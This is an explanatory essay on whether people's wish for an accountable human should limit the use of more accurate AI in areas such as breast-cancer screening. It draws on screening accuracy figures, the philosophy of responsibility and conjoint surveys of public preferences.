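# Should public demand for a blameable human limit the use of more accurate AI?

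## The decision and the words it needs

In parts of medicine, driving and public administration, an artificial intelligence (AI) system may make fewer errors than the people who now make the decisions. Many people affected by those decisions still want a person they can hold to account. When the more accurate option leaves no such person, a regulator, hospital, developer or citizen has to decide whether accuracy or accountability should take priority, and to what extent.

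A hospital that screens women for breast cancer might have an AI that reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and misses fewer cancers than its doctors do. Its patients, however, want a doctor to be responsible for each result. If the hospital lets the AI read the images alone, fewer women will go home with an undetected cancer. If it has a doctor read every image, each woman will know whose judgement she relied on, but some will be diagnosed later than they would have been with the AI alone.

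New York's public hospitals already face a version of this choice. Their system, the biggest in the United States, could soon replace some of its radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, with AI, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system* reported that its chief executive, Mitchell Katz, is prepared to start in some circumstances once regulation allows it, partly to reduce costs. In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, the neuroradiologist Rishi Seth objects that anything that replaces a doctor must be able to bear responsibility for the consequences as well as perform well technically. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted the position that AI should assist physicians, not decide autonomously. Both sides have a stake in the answer,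 which is professional for Seth and the AMA and budgetary for Katz.

### Four arrangements

The table sets out four options for the hospital. They differ in who settles each result and in whether the result has a blameable human, meaning an identifiable person whom others can blame, fairly or unfairly, for that particular decision.

| Arrangement | Who settles each result | Blameable human for that result |
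|---|---|---|
| Human alone | A doctor, or several, without AI | The doctors who read the image |
| Human advised by AI | A doctor who can see the AI's marks or score | The doctor who read the image |
| Human sign-off | The AI proposes "recall" or "clear"; a doctor must approve each proposal | The doctor who approved |
| AI alone | The AI; an organisation answers for the results | None |

The two middle rows are easy to confuse. When the AI advises a doctor, she forms her own judgement and treats its output as one input, whereas under sign-off the AI makes the judgement and she approves or rejects it. The words "or unfairly" in the definition matter most under sign-off, because a doctor who has to approve results faster than she can check them has still signed every one.

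Existing programmes mix these arrangements. Many European services use double reading, in which two people read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis, distinguishes three ways of adding AI: as an independent second reader, as a triage tool that sorts the images first, or as an overlay of marks that both radiologists see while they read. The overlay is advice. With AI as the second reader, one doctor still reads every image and another settles disagreements, so a human contributes to each result. With triage, a service that sends low-risk images to one doctor instead of two still has a human read every image, but one that sends them to no doctor uses AI alone for those women and a different arrangement for the rest.

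*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* includes an option of this last kind for all women, in which no human reads the mammogram for the initial decision. A woman whom the AI recalls still sees doctors, who examine her and order further tests. The lack of a doctor mainly affects women whom the AI clears, who may have no human look at their images until the next screening round.

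Someone can still be in charge under AI alone. Mourão and Juliasse (2026), in *Accountability for large language models in health care*, describe how neglect can leave nobody in charge: a patient follows a chatbot's advice and comes to harm, but the clinician did not write the advice, the hospital had approved the tool for a less risky purpose, and the vendor disclaims clinical liability. They propose a charter, agreed before use, that names an accountable party at the vendor, the institution and the clinical service for every foreseeable kind of failure. They do not propose AI alone, and in their worked example a clinician confirms each decision about urgency, but the charter would also work under AI alone. The deputy medical director in their example answers for having approved the system and its intended use. She is not a blameable human for a particular result, even though the charter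 names her, because she has made no decision about any one patient.

### What "more accurate" means

The claim that an AI "misses fewer cancers" is incomplete without stating which cases were used, what the AI was compared with, and how much each kind of error matters. Those choices make the largest differences in this example.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI on past images from 115,973 women at five services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). They compared its results with those of the first human reader, counting a woman as having cancer if it was found within 39 months. Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer who were flagged, was 54.1% for the AI and 43.7% for the reader. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared,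 was 94.3% for the AI and 95.2% for the reader.

By those figures, the AI found about 1.8 more cancers per 1,000 women and recalled about nine more women who had no cancer. If every error counts equally, the AI is the less accurate reader, with roughly 64 errors per 1,000 women against the human's 57. It comes out ahead only if a missed cancer is at least five times as bad as a false alarm. That view is hardly extreme, but it is a value judgment, and someone has to make it before accuracy can be used to choose between the two readers.

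The number of extra false alarms for each extra cancer found also depends on what the AI is compared with. These services used two readers for every woman, with a panel to arbitrate. This full procedure recalled 4.0% of women and found 8.03 cancers per 1,000, while the AI recalled 6.5% and found 9.33 per 1,000. On those figures, the AI produced about eighteen extra false alarms for each extra cancer found, instead of the five when compared with the first reader alone. This is partly because the researchers had set the AI's threshold, the score above which it recalls a woman, to favour sensitivity. Their later analysis suggested that a stricter threshold could cut false alarms and still keep detection competitive.

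The results also depend on which cases are counted. Among women attending for the first time, with no earlier images to compare, the AI recalled 7.1% and the first reader 11.8%, while the AI found at least as many cancers, so for that group there is hardly any trade-off. The length of follow-up matters too. The AI's sensitivity was 54% when Kelly and colleagues included cancers that surfaced later and 91% when they counted only those detected by screening, and a brochure could truthfully print either figure.

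Results on old images may not hold at a new site. The same team ran the system at 12 London sites across two services, without letting its output influence care. In the first weeks it marked 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team had tuned the threshold on images from about eight years earlier, and the machines, the readers' habits and the mix of patients had all changed since then. After an adjustment, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, while the human readers' rate was 4.7% at both services.

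An accuracy gain is the fall in the error rate when one arrangement replaces another on the same cases, with a stated weight on each kind of error. Avoidable harm is harm that would not have happened under an available arrangement with fewer errors. The NHS figures above measure the AI reading alone. They do not give an accuracy gain for a doctor who reads with the AI's advice or signs off its proposals, because the researchers did not test how doctors behave when they see its output.

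### Cause, blame, answerability and liability

"Who is responsible?" combines several questions. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, a 2025 scoping review, notes that writers in the field use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably. For the hospital's decision, it helps to ask separately who caused the harm, who deserves blame for it, who owes an explanation, and who is legally liable.

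Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, discusses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the family an explanation and an apology. Someone who opens a door and unforeseeably breaks a vase behind it also causes damage without fault, but owes nobody an explanation. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener attributes the difference to the driver's prior obligation to guard against hitting people, since nobody has a similar obligation to guard against vases behind doors.

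Doctors resemble the driver. They have a professional duty to prevent harm to their patients, so a doctor who misses a cancer owes an explanation even if any competent colleague would have missed it too. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), she must first be asked for an answer, and she can be blamed only if she can neither justify nor excuse what she did.

Answerability here means the duty of a person or organisation to explain a decision, repair the harm and accept the consequences. Some philosophers limit it to giving reasons, but the wider sense suits the hospital better. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, defend a similarly broad notion that includes apology, remedy and reform. They imagine a clinician who cannot say, even in hindsight, why she misdiagnosed a patient but is still answerable for the error. By the same logic, a hospital that cannot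 reconstruct why its AI cleared a particular image can still answer for the decision by apologising, repairing the harm and reforming its practices.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or face punishment for it, and it can fall on a company as well as a person. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* points out that who is liable depends on the jurisdiction, how regulators classify the AI system, the rules for negligence and defective products, and the contracts between the parties.

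All four can fall on different parties in a single case. Suppose the hospital runs its AI alone and buys new mammography machines. The images look slightly different, the AI's scores drift, and it clears a woman who has a tumour. The AI's reading caused the delay in her treatment. The head of imaging had ignored a warning about the new machines, so he deserves blame. The hospital owes her an explanation and whatever care can still help. The manufacturer may have to pay if a court finds the product defective. If there had been no warning and everybody had tested the machines with proper care, nobody would be to blame, but the AI's reading would still have caused the delay, the hospital would still owe her an explanation, and the manufacturer might still be liable.

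A responsibility gap occurs when an AI causes harm and no human can justly be blamed for it. Andreas Matthias, who described the problem in 2004, traced it to learning systems that neither their makers nor their users can fully predict or control.

Giubilini recounts an example from Matthias of a lung-cancer detector that its designers built to miss as few tumours as possible. It therefore raises more false alarms, and some patients undergo needless treatment. Nobody seems to be to blame for this, though philosophers dispute whether such gaps in responsibility are real. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses a similar term, "accountability vacuum", for a different problem, namely duties that institutions have failed to assign clearly or to carry out. Assigning duties better can fill such a vacuum, but it cannot by itself make anyone deserve blame for an error that nobody could have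 foreseen.

### What accountability is for

People who ask for accountability after a harm may want any of four things: an explanation of what happened, compensation in money or further care, prevention of the same error for the next patient, or punishment.

Crocker, Cromwell and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-reported harm from NHS treatment or care*, surveyed about 10,000 people in Great Britain, of whom 988 said that the NHS had harmed them in the previous three years. When asked what they wanted from the provider, with several answers allowed, 44.4% chose treatment or care to put the harm right, 34.8% an explanation, 27.1% an apology, 25.0% staff training and 20.9% an investigation. Only 10.0% wanted disciplinary action and 8.6% money. Most of these people, who had been harmed by a largely human service, therefore did not ask for punishment. But more than a third of them had suffered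 from a lack of access to care, where there may be no single clinician to discipline, and the answers don't show how the same people would feel about a machine's mistake.

A blameable human can supply all four, but is not obviously the best way to supply some of them. Compensation depends more on having someone who can pay than on having someone to blame. In New Zealand, an injured patient claims money from a national no-fault insurer and complains about the care to a separate commissioner. Disciplining one radiologist may help prevent errors by making her and her colleagues more careful, while correcting an AI's threshold changes how it reads every later image. If the correction is wrong, those readings get worse.

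Explanation is harder to provide. A doctor can at least explain her mistake to the patient, even if her account is partly guesswork. An organisation can show its logs, error rates and reasons for choosing an AI system, but it may not be able to explain why a particular image received its score. Kelly and colleagues encountered a small practical form of this problem when the NHS screening software required a reason for each recall and the AI did not supply one.

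An organisation is a weaker substitute for a blameable person in punishment than in any other function. A court can fine a company, but Vallor and Vierkant argue that after some grave harms, fining the company without blaming anyone in particular will not satisfy the victims or restore public trust. They give the example of a self-driving car that drives through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam. A tumour missed on a screening image provokes less outrage, and a patient who would accept an explanation and prompt treatment from the hospital may not need anyone to blame.

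## Measuring how much accuracy people would give up

A hospital considering whether to keep a blameable human, when doing so would reduce accuracy, needs to know how much accuracy its patients would give up. Opinion polls show that many people want a human involved, but they provide little evidence of how large a loss people would accept.

Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reports a Gallup survey in which over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment, but only if a clinician could review and override them. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, describes patients as more comfortable than doctors with such decisions, as long as human oversight remains. Gallup's condition is less strict than requiring human sign-off,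 because a clinician who can override a decision may never look at it.

A Pew Research Center poll of 3,488 US adults in June 2026 found less comfort with AI than Gallup did. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final Calls*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report that 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own healthcare for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Much of the difference may come from the wording, since Gallup's respondents could make their comfort conditional on a clinician's override. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that the share of adults open to AI as part of their care had fallen to 42%, from 52% in 2024.

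None of these figures measures a willingness to give up accuracy. In the Pew survey, 37% of respondents thought AI would improve patients' health and 36% thought AI would worsen it. Someone in the second group who asks for a doctor doesn't think she is giving up accuracy. To measure how much accuracy people would give up to have a human decide, researchers have to tell them how accurate each option is and then make them choose.

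### How a conjoint experiment turns choices into weights

A conjoint experiment is a survey in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

1. The researchers list the features that might matter, such as the AI's accuracy and the doctor's role, and give each feature two or more levels.
2. A computer builds complete options by drawing a level for every feature.
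3. Each respondent sees two or three options side by side and picks one, then does the same with several new sets.
4. The researchers compare how often people picked options with a given level and options without it.

Because the features of each option are drawn at random, options with a doctor and options without one will, on average, be equally accurate, equally well explained and so on. Any difference in how often people choose them must therefore come from the doctor. If respondents pick 60% of the options with a doctor and 40% of those without one, including a doctor raises the probability that an option is chosen by 20 percentage points. Political scientists call this number the average marginal component effect.

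Market researchers more often work with points, which they call part-worth utilities. Each level earns some points, an option's score is the sum of its levels' points, and a formula known as the logit rule converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%.

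With either method, the weight of a feature depends on the levels the researchers chose to offer. Travellers who compare flights costing between £100 and £101 will appear not to care about price. Accuracy can appear unimportant for the same reason, and this explains much of the disagreement between the two main medical experiments.

### A responsible physician in Denmark

*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports a conjoint experiment on AI in Danish hospitals. The researchers drew six features of AI systems from two focus groups and the existing literature. They invited 1,678 members of a consumer panel, meant to represent Danish adults, and 1,027 completed the survey. Each person made twelve choices, each time picking one of three AI systems that might diagnose them or suggest their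 treatment, or "None of these".

| Feature | Least popular level (points) | Most popular level (points) | Span | Published weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the decision | System (−1.900) | Physician (1.900) | 3.800 | 46.8% |
| Explanation | None available (−0.836) | As explainable as a physician's decision (1.106) | 1.942 | 27.3% |
| Test for discrimination | No (−0.602) | Yes (0.602) | 1.204 | 14.8% |
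| Performance | Equal to a physician's (−0.319) | Significantly better (0.267) | 0.586 | 6.6% |
| Type of decision | Treatment planning (−0.123) | Diagnosis (0.123) | 0.246 | 3.0% |
| Severity of disease | Any (−0.060) | Less severe only (0.060) | 0.120 | 1.5% |

Each feature's published weight matches its highest score divided by the sum of all the features' highest scores. Analysts usually use the gap between each feature's highest and lowest scores instead. That would give responsibility a weight of 48.1% and performance 7.4%, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

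The points also allow a direct comparison of responsibility and performance. Suppose one system performs as well as a physician and leaves a physician responsible, while another performs significantly better but is itself responsible, and the two are otherwise alike. The first system gains 3.80 points for responsibility and loses 0.586 for performance, a lead of 3.214. By the logit rule, an average respondent would choose it about 96% of the time. Ploug and colleagues do not report this figure, which assumes that their points are on the ordinary logit scale and describes one person with average preferences. A real population would be less unanimous because people's preferences differ.

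Respondents valued having a physician responsible about as much as three other improvements combined. A system that performs significantly better than a physician, explains itself as well as a physician and has passed a test for discrimination scores 3.73 points higher than one that only equals a physician, explains nothing and has not been tested for discrimination. If a physician is responsible only for the worse system, its score rises by 3.80 points, and the average respondent is about equally likely to choose either system.

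The lowest level of performance on offer in the experiment was "equally good as physician's", so nobody had to choose between a responsible physician and care worse than today's. Respondents turned down an improvement, which is easier than accepting a loss, even though a hospital would have to count any harm the improvement could have prevented as avoidable. Ploug and colleagues left out worse systems because they did not expect hospitals to adopt them, and they acknowledge that including such systems would probably have changed how much weight respondents gave to performance.

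The size of the improvement people would give up is also unknown. "Significantly better" could mean one fewer missed cancer per 1,000 women, or twenty fewer. Ploug and colleagues used words instead of percentages because percentages can be hard to understand and can suggest more precision than anyone has about a system in routine use. That is a fair reason, but as a result a hospital cannot use the 96% to work out how many extra missed diagnoses its patients would tolerate.

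The experiment also let respondents choose only between a physician and the "system" as the responsible party. A computer system can't pay compensation or lose a licence, so many people may have read the second option as "nobody is responsible". No option had AI working alone with a hospital or manufacturer responsible for the results. The 46.8% therefore shows how much Danes prefer a responsible physician to a responsible machine. They might give up much less accuracy to have a physician responsible instead of a hospital.

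The preference was widespread. Performance mattered more to younger, better educated and urban respondents, but not enough to fundamentally change the features' order of importance. Ploug and colleagues also found no significant link between respondents' recent contact with the health service and the weights they gave the features. But 89% of respondents had "some" or "a lot" of trust in physicians, so the result may not carry over to a country where patients trust them less.

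### A clinician in the room in the United States

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2024, they asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a worrying rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In each imagined visit, a medical professional directs the patient to a booth that takes a photograph, and an AI gives an initial diagnosis. Respondents compared six pairs of visits and chose the one they would prefer in each pair.

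| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Added probability of choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 0.325 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 0.248 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 0.191 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 0.184 |
| AI trained on data representing the US population | No information about the data | 0.119 |
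| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No approval | 0.111 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known medical centre | No certification | 0.111 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 0.078 |

An effect of 0.184 means that respondents chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. When only one visit in a pair had a clinician, they chose that one about 68% of the time. The best level of performance had a much larger effect than having a clinician, and Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most.

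That conclusion depends on the baseline. The American experiment included an AI that performs worse than a general practitioner (GP), which the Danish experiment did not, and avoiding such an AI accounts for 0.191 of the 0.325. Going from GP level to better than a specialist adds only 0.134, less than the clinician's 0.184. If the comparison starts from an AI about as good as an ordinary doctor, as it did in Denmark, Americans also value the human more than the accuracy gain.

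The two experiments found the same order of preference but different strengths. In the Danish results, responsibility is worth 6.5 times the whole step in performance, while in the American results a clinician is worth about 1.4 times the comparable step. Part of this gap may arise because the Danish survey offered the odd alternative of a responsible machine, and part because the American experiment asked about a rash while the Danish survey left the diseases unspecified. Describing performance in words rather than numbers cannot explain much of the gap, since Bracic and colleagues also used words.

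Because the American scale includes an AI worse than a GP, we can use it to estimate roughly how much accuracy respondents would give up to have a clinician present. If the effects simply add up, an AI at GP level with a clinician scores 0.191 + 0.184 = 0.375, which is higher than the 0.325 for a better-than-specialist AI without one. An AI worse than a GP scores only 0.184 with a clinician. On these figures, an average respondent would accept a drop from better than a specialist to GP level to have a clinician present, but not a drop below GP level.

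Additivity is a strong assumption here because the 0.184 is an average over visits with every level of AI performance. In about a quarter of those visits the AI was worse than a GP, and a clinician is most obviously useful when the AI is poor. Her presence may matter less when the AI outperforms specialists, which is when a hospital would consider removing her. Bracic and colleagues averaged over all the other features, so their published effects can't show whether it does, but splitting the same 36,000 ratings by level of AI performance might.

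Adding the effects of the three certifications relies on the same assumption, and Bracic and colleagues warn that their design does not allow them to evaluate combinations of certifications. The sum, 0.111 + 0.111 + 0.078 = 0.300, is well above the clinician's 0.184 and would make certification a plausible substitute for her. But a patient who knows that the FDA has approved an AI may gain little further reassurance from a local hospital's approval, in which case the combined effect is less than 0.300.

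The clinician in this experiment was also "present", which is different from being responsible. Respondents weren't told who would make the final diagnosis or answer for a mistake. Someone might want a clinician there to look at the rash directly, answer questions or offer comfort. A radiologist may be responsible for a mammogram without ever meeting the woman. If patients value presence, a hospital could run the AI alone and still have a nurse explain the result, and the reading would not need a blameable human.

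### Cases where accuracy outweighed the human

Outside medicine, people have usually given less weight to human involvement. For *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath and colleagues (2023) ran a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people about the processing of visas and parking permits. In *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) reports that accuracy had the largest effect on which AI system people chose in both settings, while more human involvement had only a modest effect. Bogiatzis-Gibbons suspects that the verbal descriptions used in Denmark may have played down accuracy. The difference in stakes may also explain the result, since an applicant can usually correct a mistake about a parking permit.

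Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch, two American law professors, surveyed about 4,000 people and described the survey in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* Each respondent considered one of four decisions: who wins a coffee-shop gift card, who gets a bank loan, who enters a clinical trial of a promising treatment, or who pays a traffic fine of several hundred dollars. Bambauer and Risch randomly assigned each respondent a human or algorithmic decisionmaker, described the cost, speed and accuracy of both, and let the respondent switch.

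When one decision-maker had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74% of respondents chose the more accurate one. When the two were equally accurate, respondents split almost evenly. With no information about accuracy, 65% chose the human. This last result is a reason to be cautious about opinion polls, which seldom give error rates. Some people may prefer a human because they guess that the human makes fewer mistakes, and a hospital with good evidence could correct that guess.

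Price mattered more than accuracy in this survey. Only 26% of respondents chose an error-prone algorithm over a human of unknown accuracy when the two cost the same, but 42% did so when the algorithm offered a better price. Higher stakes made people only a little more likely to choose the human. 56% wanted a person to decide the traffic fine, compared with about 44% for the gift card. All four decisions affected only the person choosing, and a missed tumour is far more serious than a fine. Bambauer and Risch asked people who should decide but not who should answer for an error.

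A British experiment on children's social care comes closer to what the hospital needs. According to its registration, *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care* (2025), Daniel Bogiatzis-Gibbons planned to survey 2,211 British adults in July and August 2025 about computer programs that help social workers screen reports of possible abuse or neglect. The record, last updated in July 2025, contains no results, but the design improves on earlier studies in two ways.

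The survey tells respondents that, of every 100 children referred, social workers on their own wrongly close the cases of 10 who are at risk and wrongly send another 10 who are safe on to further investigation. Each program reduces each kind of error by between 0 and 10 children. Researchers can then estimate how many errors of one kind people would accept to avoid one of the other. A similar survey on breast screening could show whether the public weighs missed cancers heavily enough against false alarms to favour the AI in the NHS comparison.

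The design also expresses the value of a safeguard as a number of children, which neither Ploug's nor Bracic's study can do. In some versions the program only makes a recommendation to the social worker, and in others it makes a preliminary decision that stands unless the social worker overrides it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons values the advisory role by dividing the points people give it by the points they give to each error avoided. To use invented numbers, if "recommendation only" were worth 0.3 points and each at-risk child correctly kept under review were worth 0.1, the average respondent would accept three more missed children in every 100 to keep the program advisory.

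Every option in the experiment includes a social worker, so it can measure how much accuracy people would give up for a human to lead, but not how much they would give up to have a blameable human at all. Respondents also imagine themselves as council workers choosing a program for other people's children. Parents who face an investigation might choose differently.

### Averages, inconsistent answers and hypothetical choices

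In almost every conjoint experiment, the average effect mixes how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites a criticism by Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik that a small group who will only ever vote for a man can outweigh a majority with a mild preference for equality. Similarly, the clinician's 0.184 could come from nearly everyone leaning slightly towards a human, or from a minority who insist on one while the rest hardly care. A hospital could offer an insistent minority a human reader and use the AI alone for the others, but this is less attractive if nearly everyone leans slightly towards a human. Bogiatzis-Gibbons plans to use statistical models that estimate how much people's preferences differ, and the medical experiments would benefit from such models too.

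Some respondents also contradict themselves. Only about 80% of people made consistent choices in work by Clayton and colleagues that Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes. Random mistakes like these shrink the measured effects towards zero, so the true preferences for both accuracy and the clinician may be stronger than the survey estimates. The British experiment repeats its first choice at the end with the two programs swapped, so researchers can measure how often respondents change their answers and correct for it.

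The most awkward weakness is that the choices are hypothetical. A respondent who picks the responsible physician over a more accurate AI faces no added risk of a missed cancer. Economists have repeatedly found that people overstate in surveys what they would pay for things, and people may also overstate how much accuracy they would give up for a human safeguard. Survey answers can still be informative. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites a study of immigration by Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto in which survey effects were in line with those in real decisions.

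People's reported behaviour gives some reason to doubt that they always insist on a clinician. In the poll by Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center, 51% of adults said they had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a medical professional. This shows that people sometimes forgo a human's involvement when getting it is a burden. It does not show that they would turn down an available doctor, because for many of them the alternative may have been a long wait or no advice.

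### A checklist for a sound measurement

A hospital that commissions its own survey, or a regulator who receives one as evidence, can check for the following.

- Error rates appear as numbers, with both kinds of error shown separately. For breast screening, that means cancers missed and women recalled unnecessarily per 1,000 women, for the doctor, for the AI, and for the two together. The survey should also check that respondents understood the figures.
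- The range includes real losses. Some options should keep the doctor but miss more cancers than the current service does, and the losses should grow until a good share of respondents abandon the doctor. If most still choose her at the largest loss on offer, the survey has found only a lower limit on the price.
- Presence, decision-making and responsibility vary separately. An option might have a nurse explain the result, an AI make the decision and the hospital answer for errors. Unless an answerable organisation is among the choices, the survey cannot say whether people want a blameable human or simply don't want to be left with nobody.
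- The analysis reports the value of a human at each level of the AI's accuracy, and how much people differ. An average over good and bad systems says little about the system that a hospital actually plans to use.
- At least one choice appears twice, so that the analysts can correct for inconsistent answers.
- Where possible, people make real choices. In a supervised trial, a screening service could give women the error rates and let them choose between a human reader and the AI. It should vary the default at random, because Bambauer and Risch found that about 60% of people stayed with whichever decision-maker they were first given, and a service that preselects one option could otherwise mistake inertia for demand.

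## Finding out why people want a responsible human

A survey can show that patients would accept more missed cancers to keep a doctor responsible without showing why. One woman might doubt that the AI is better than a radiologist, and another might hope that a good radiologist will get her case exactly right. Others might want somebody to explain the result, want a say in how the hospital reaches it, or want whoever makes a mistake to face consequences.

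Each reason calls for a different response. Good evidence about error rates might reassure the woman who doubts the AI, but it wouldn't satisfy the woman who wants someone to punish. If the hospital treats every answer as a demand for a blameable human, it may accept more missed cancers to address concerns it could have addressed another way.

### Doubt that the AI is better

People who ask for a human may expect fewer mistakes, as Bambauer and Risch's survey suggested. Bansak and Paulson (2024) examined this in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, a conjoint experiment with about 9,000 Americans. Some respondents compared decision-makers that choose which defendants to jail before trial, and the rest compared decision-makers that approve bank loans. Respondents saw how often the defendants each one released committed crimes, or how often its borrowers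 failed to repay. They also saw how often it wrongly jailed or turned down white people and minority people.

About a third of the respondents always saw a human paired with an algorithm. A computer drew the error rates for both from the same ranges, so neither performed better on average. Respondents still chose the human more often, by 7.6 percentage points in the crime scenario (roughly 54 to 46) and 4.3 in the loan scenario (roughly 52 to 48).

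Bansak and Paulson also asked respondents which kind of decision-maker does better in the real world. In the crime scenario, people who thought humans were both fairer and better at keeping crime down chose the human 63% of the time. People who thought the same of algorithms chose the algorithm 56% of the time. The overall figure implies that everyone else chose the human about 53% of the time. The average preference for a human therefore came mostly from people who expected humans to do better.

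It is odd that these expectations mattered, since respondents had the error rates in front of them. They may not have believed the figures, or they may have expected humans to do better in ways the figures left out. People who simply like human judges could also be more likely to say that human judges perform better. Bansak and Paulson can't rule out this last explanation, because they did not vary the beliefs at random and had not planned this analysis in advance. They did find that an algorithm with a crime rate 8 points lower than an otherwise identical human's would have been about as popular.

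An experiment on autonomous weapons did vary what people knew about errors. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, asked 999 Americans to imagine a military strike on a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could send a drone flown remotely by a human pilot or one that selects its own targets. With no information about errors, only 7% of respondents preferred the autonomous drone. When they read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of preferring the autonomous one doubled, which implies support of about 13%. When they read that the piloted drone was modestly more likely to do so, the odds rose another tenfold, which implies support of about 60%.

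Much of the original opposition, then, rested on a guess that the autonomous drone would make more errors. Respondents in a separate survey of 300 people put the risk of misidentifying a target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. PRC Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a later experiment by an enlarged team, which found that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded to information about risk in similar ways.

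When Rosendorf and colleagues gave the autonomous drone a much larger safety advantage, support for it hardly rose any further, and about a third of respondents still wanted the human pilot. Some of those who had seen no error rates wrote that a human should do any killing, an objection that a lower error rate does not answer.

Patients can also accept an AI's overall error rate but doubt that it applies to them. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) reports a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI when they saw it as more capable than humans and did not think the decision had to take account of them as individuals. Many people think medical decisions do have to take account of them in this way. A woman with an unusual history might believe that the AI misses fewer cancers among 100,000 women but still want a doctor to look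 at her own images. Her worry can be reasonable, because the NHS comparison of AI and human readers gave quite different results for women attending for the first time. If the hospital has error rates for women like her, it could address her worry by showing her those.

### Hope of a near-perfect answer

Some people choose the human even when they know the algorithm is better on average. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) offers an explanation based on nine studies with 4,820 participants. The studies found that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning they care more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one than about an equal difference between two bad forecasts.

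An invented example shows how this can favour a worse forecaster. Suppose a patient wants to know how many months her recovery will take. The algorithm is always wrong by four months. The doctor is exactly right half the time and wrong by ten months the other half, so her average error is five months. If every month of error bothered the patient equally, she would choose the algorithm. But suppose her dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error:

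- Algorithm: √4 = 2
- Doctor: (√0 + √10) / 2 ≈ 1.6

The patient now prefers the doctor, whose average error is larger, because the doctor offers a chance of being exactly right.

Dietvorst and Bharti found that people chose methods by how likely they thought each was to give a near-perfect answer. All else being equal, they preferred the method whose performance varied more. They were also less likely to use the best possible algorithm when outcomes were hard to predict, which is when even that algorithm is seldom exactly right.

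More evidence may not change this preference. The patient in the example already understands the figures, and a clearer chart would only show her again that the doctor is sometimes exactly right. The hospital could explain how a ten-month error would affect her plans or treatment, and she might then give large errors more weight. If she did not, she would be taking a gamble she understands.

This motive should matter less in breast screening. The decision to recall or clear a woman is either right or wrong, so the method that is right most often also offers the best chance of a perfect answer. A woman might still hope that an exceptional radiologist will read her images. But the hope of a near-perfect answer is more likely to make people want a human for a prognosis or a dose, which can be close without being exactly right.

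### Explanation and control

In the Danish experiment, people gave explanation about four times as much weight as performance. But *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) found that people put accuracy ahead of explanation when the two conflicted. Its seven studies involved 2,475 people in the United States and Britain.

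When the researchers asked about explanation on its own, people wanted it in almost every case. In one study, 261 Americans considered AI systems with accuracies from 60% to 90%. At every level, they rated the importance of an explanation at least 3.7 out of 5 on average. Two further studies, with 112 and 1,344 Americans, used a slider that ran from a completely accurate AI that explains nothing to a completely explainable AI that is not at all accurate. On average, people moved the slider towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high, although high stakes had also made them value explanation more when they didn't have to give up accuracy for it.

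The slider partly explains the disagreement with the Danish survey. An AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however good its explanations are, but every system in the Danish survey was at least as good as a physician. People seem willing to give up explanations to avoid a bad system, but many would rather keep explanations than improve a system that is already good. A hospital whose AI already matches its doctors is closer to the Danish case.

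Wanting an explanation is also separate from wanting a human to decide. In another of these studies, 170 people rated twenty uses of AI. Half read that the AI made recommendations to a human, and the other half read that it decided on the human's behalf. Nussberger and colleagues found no significant difference in how much explanation the two groups wanted. Putting a doctor in charge would therefore not satisfy people who want an explanation if she could not explain the AI's recommendation either.

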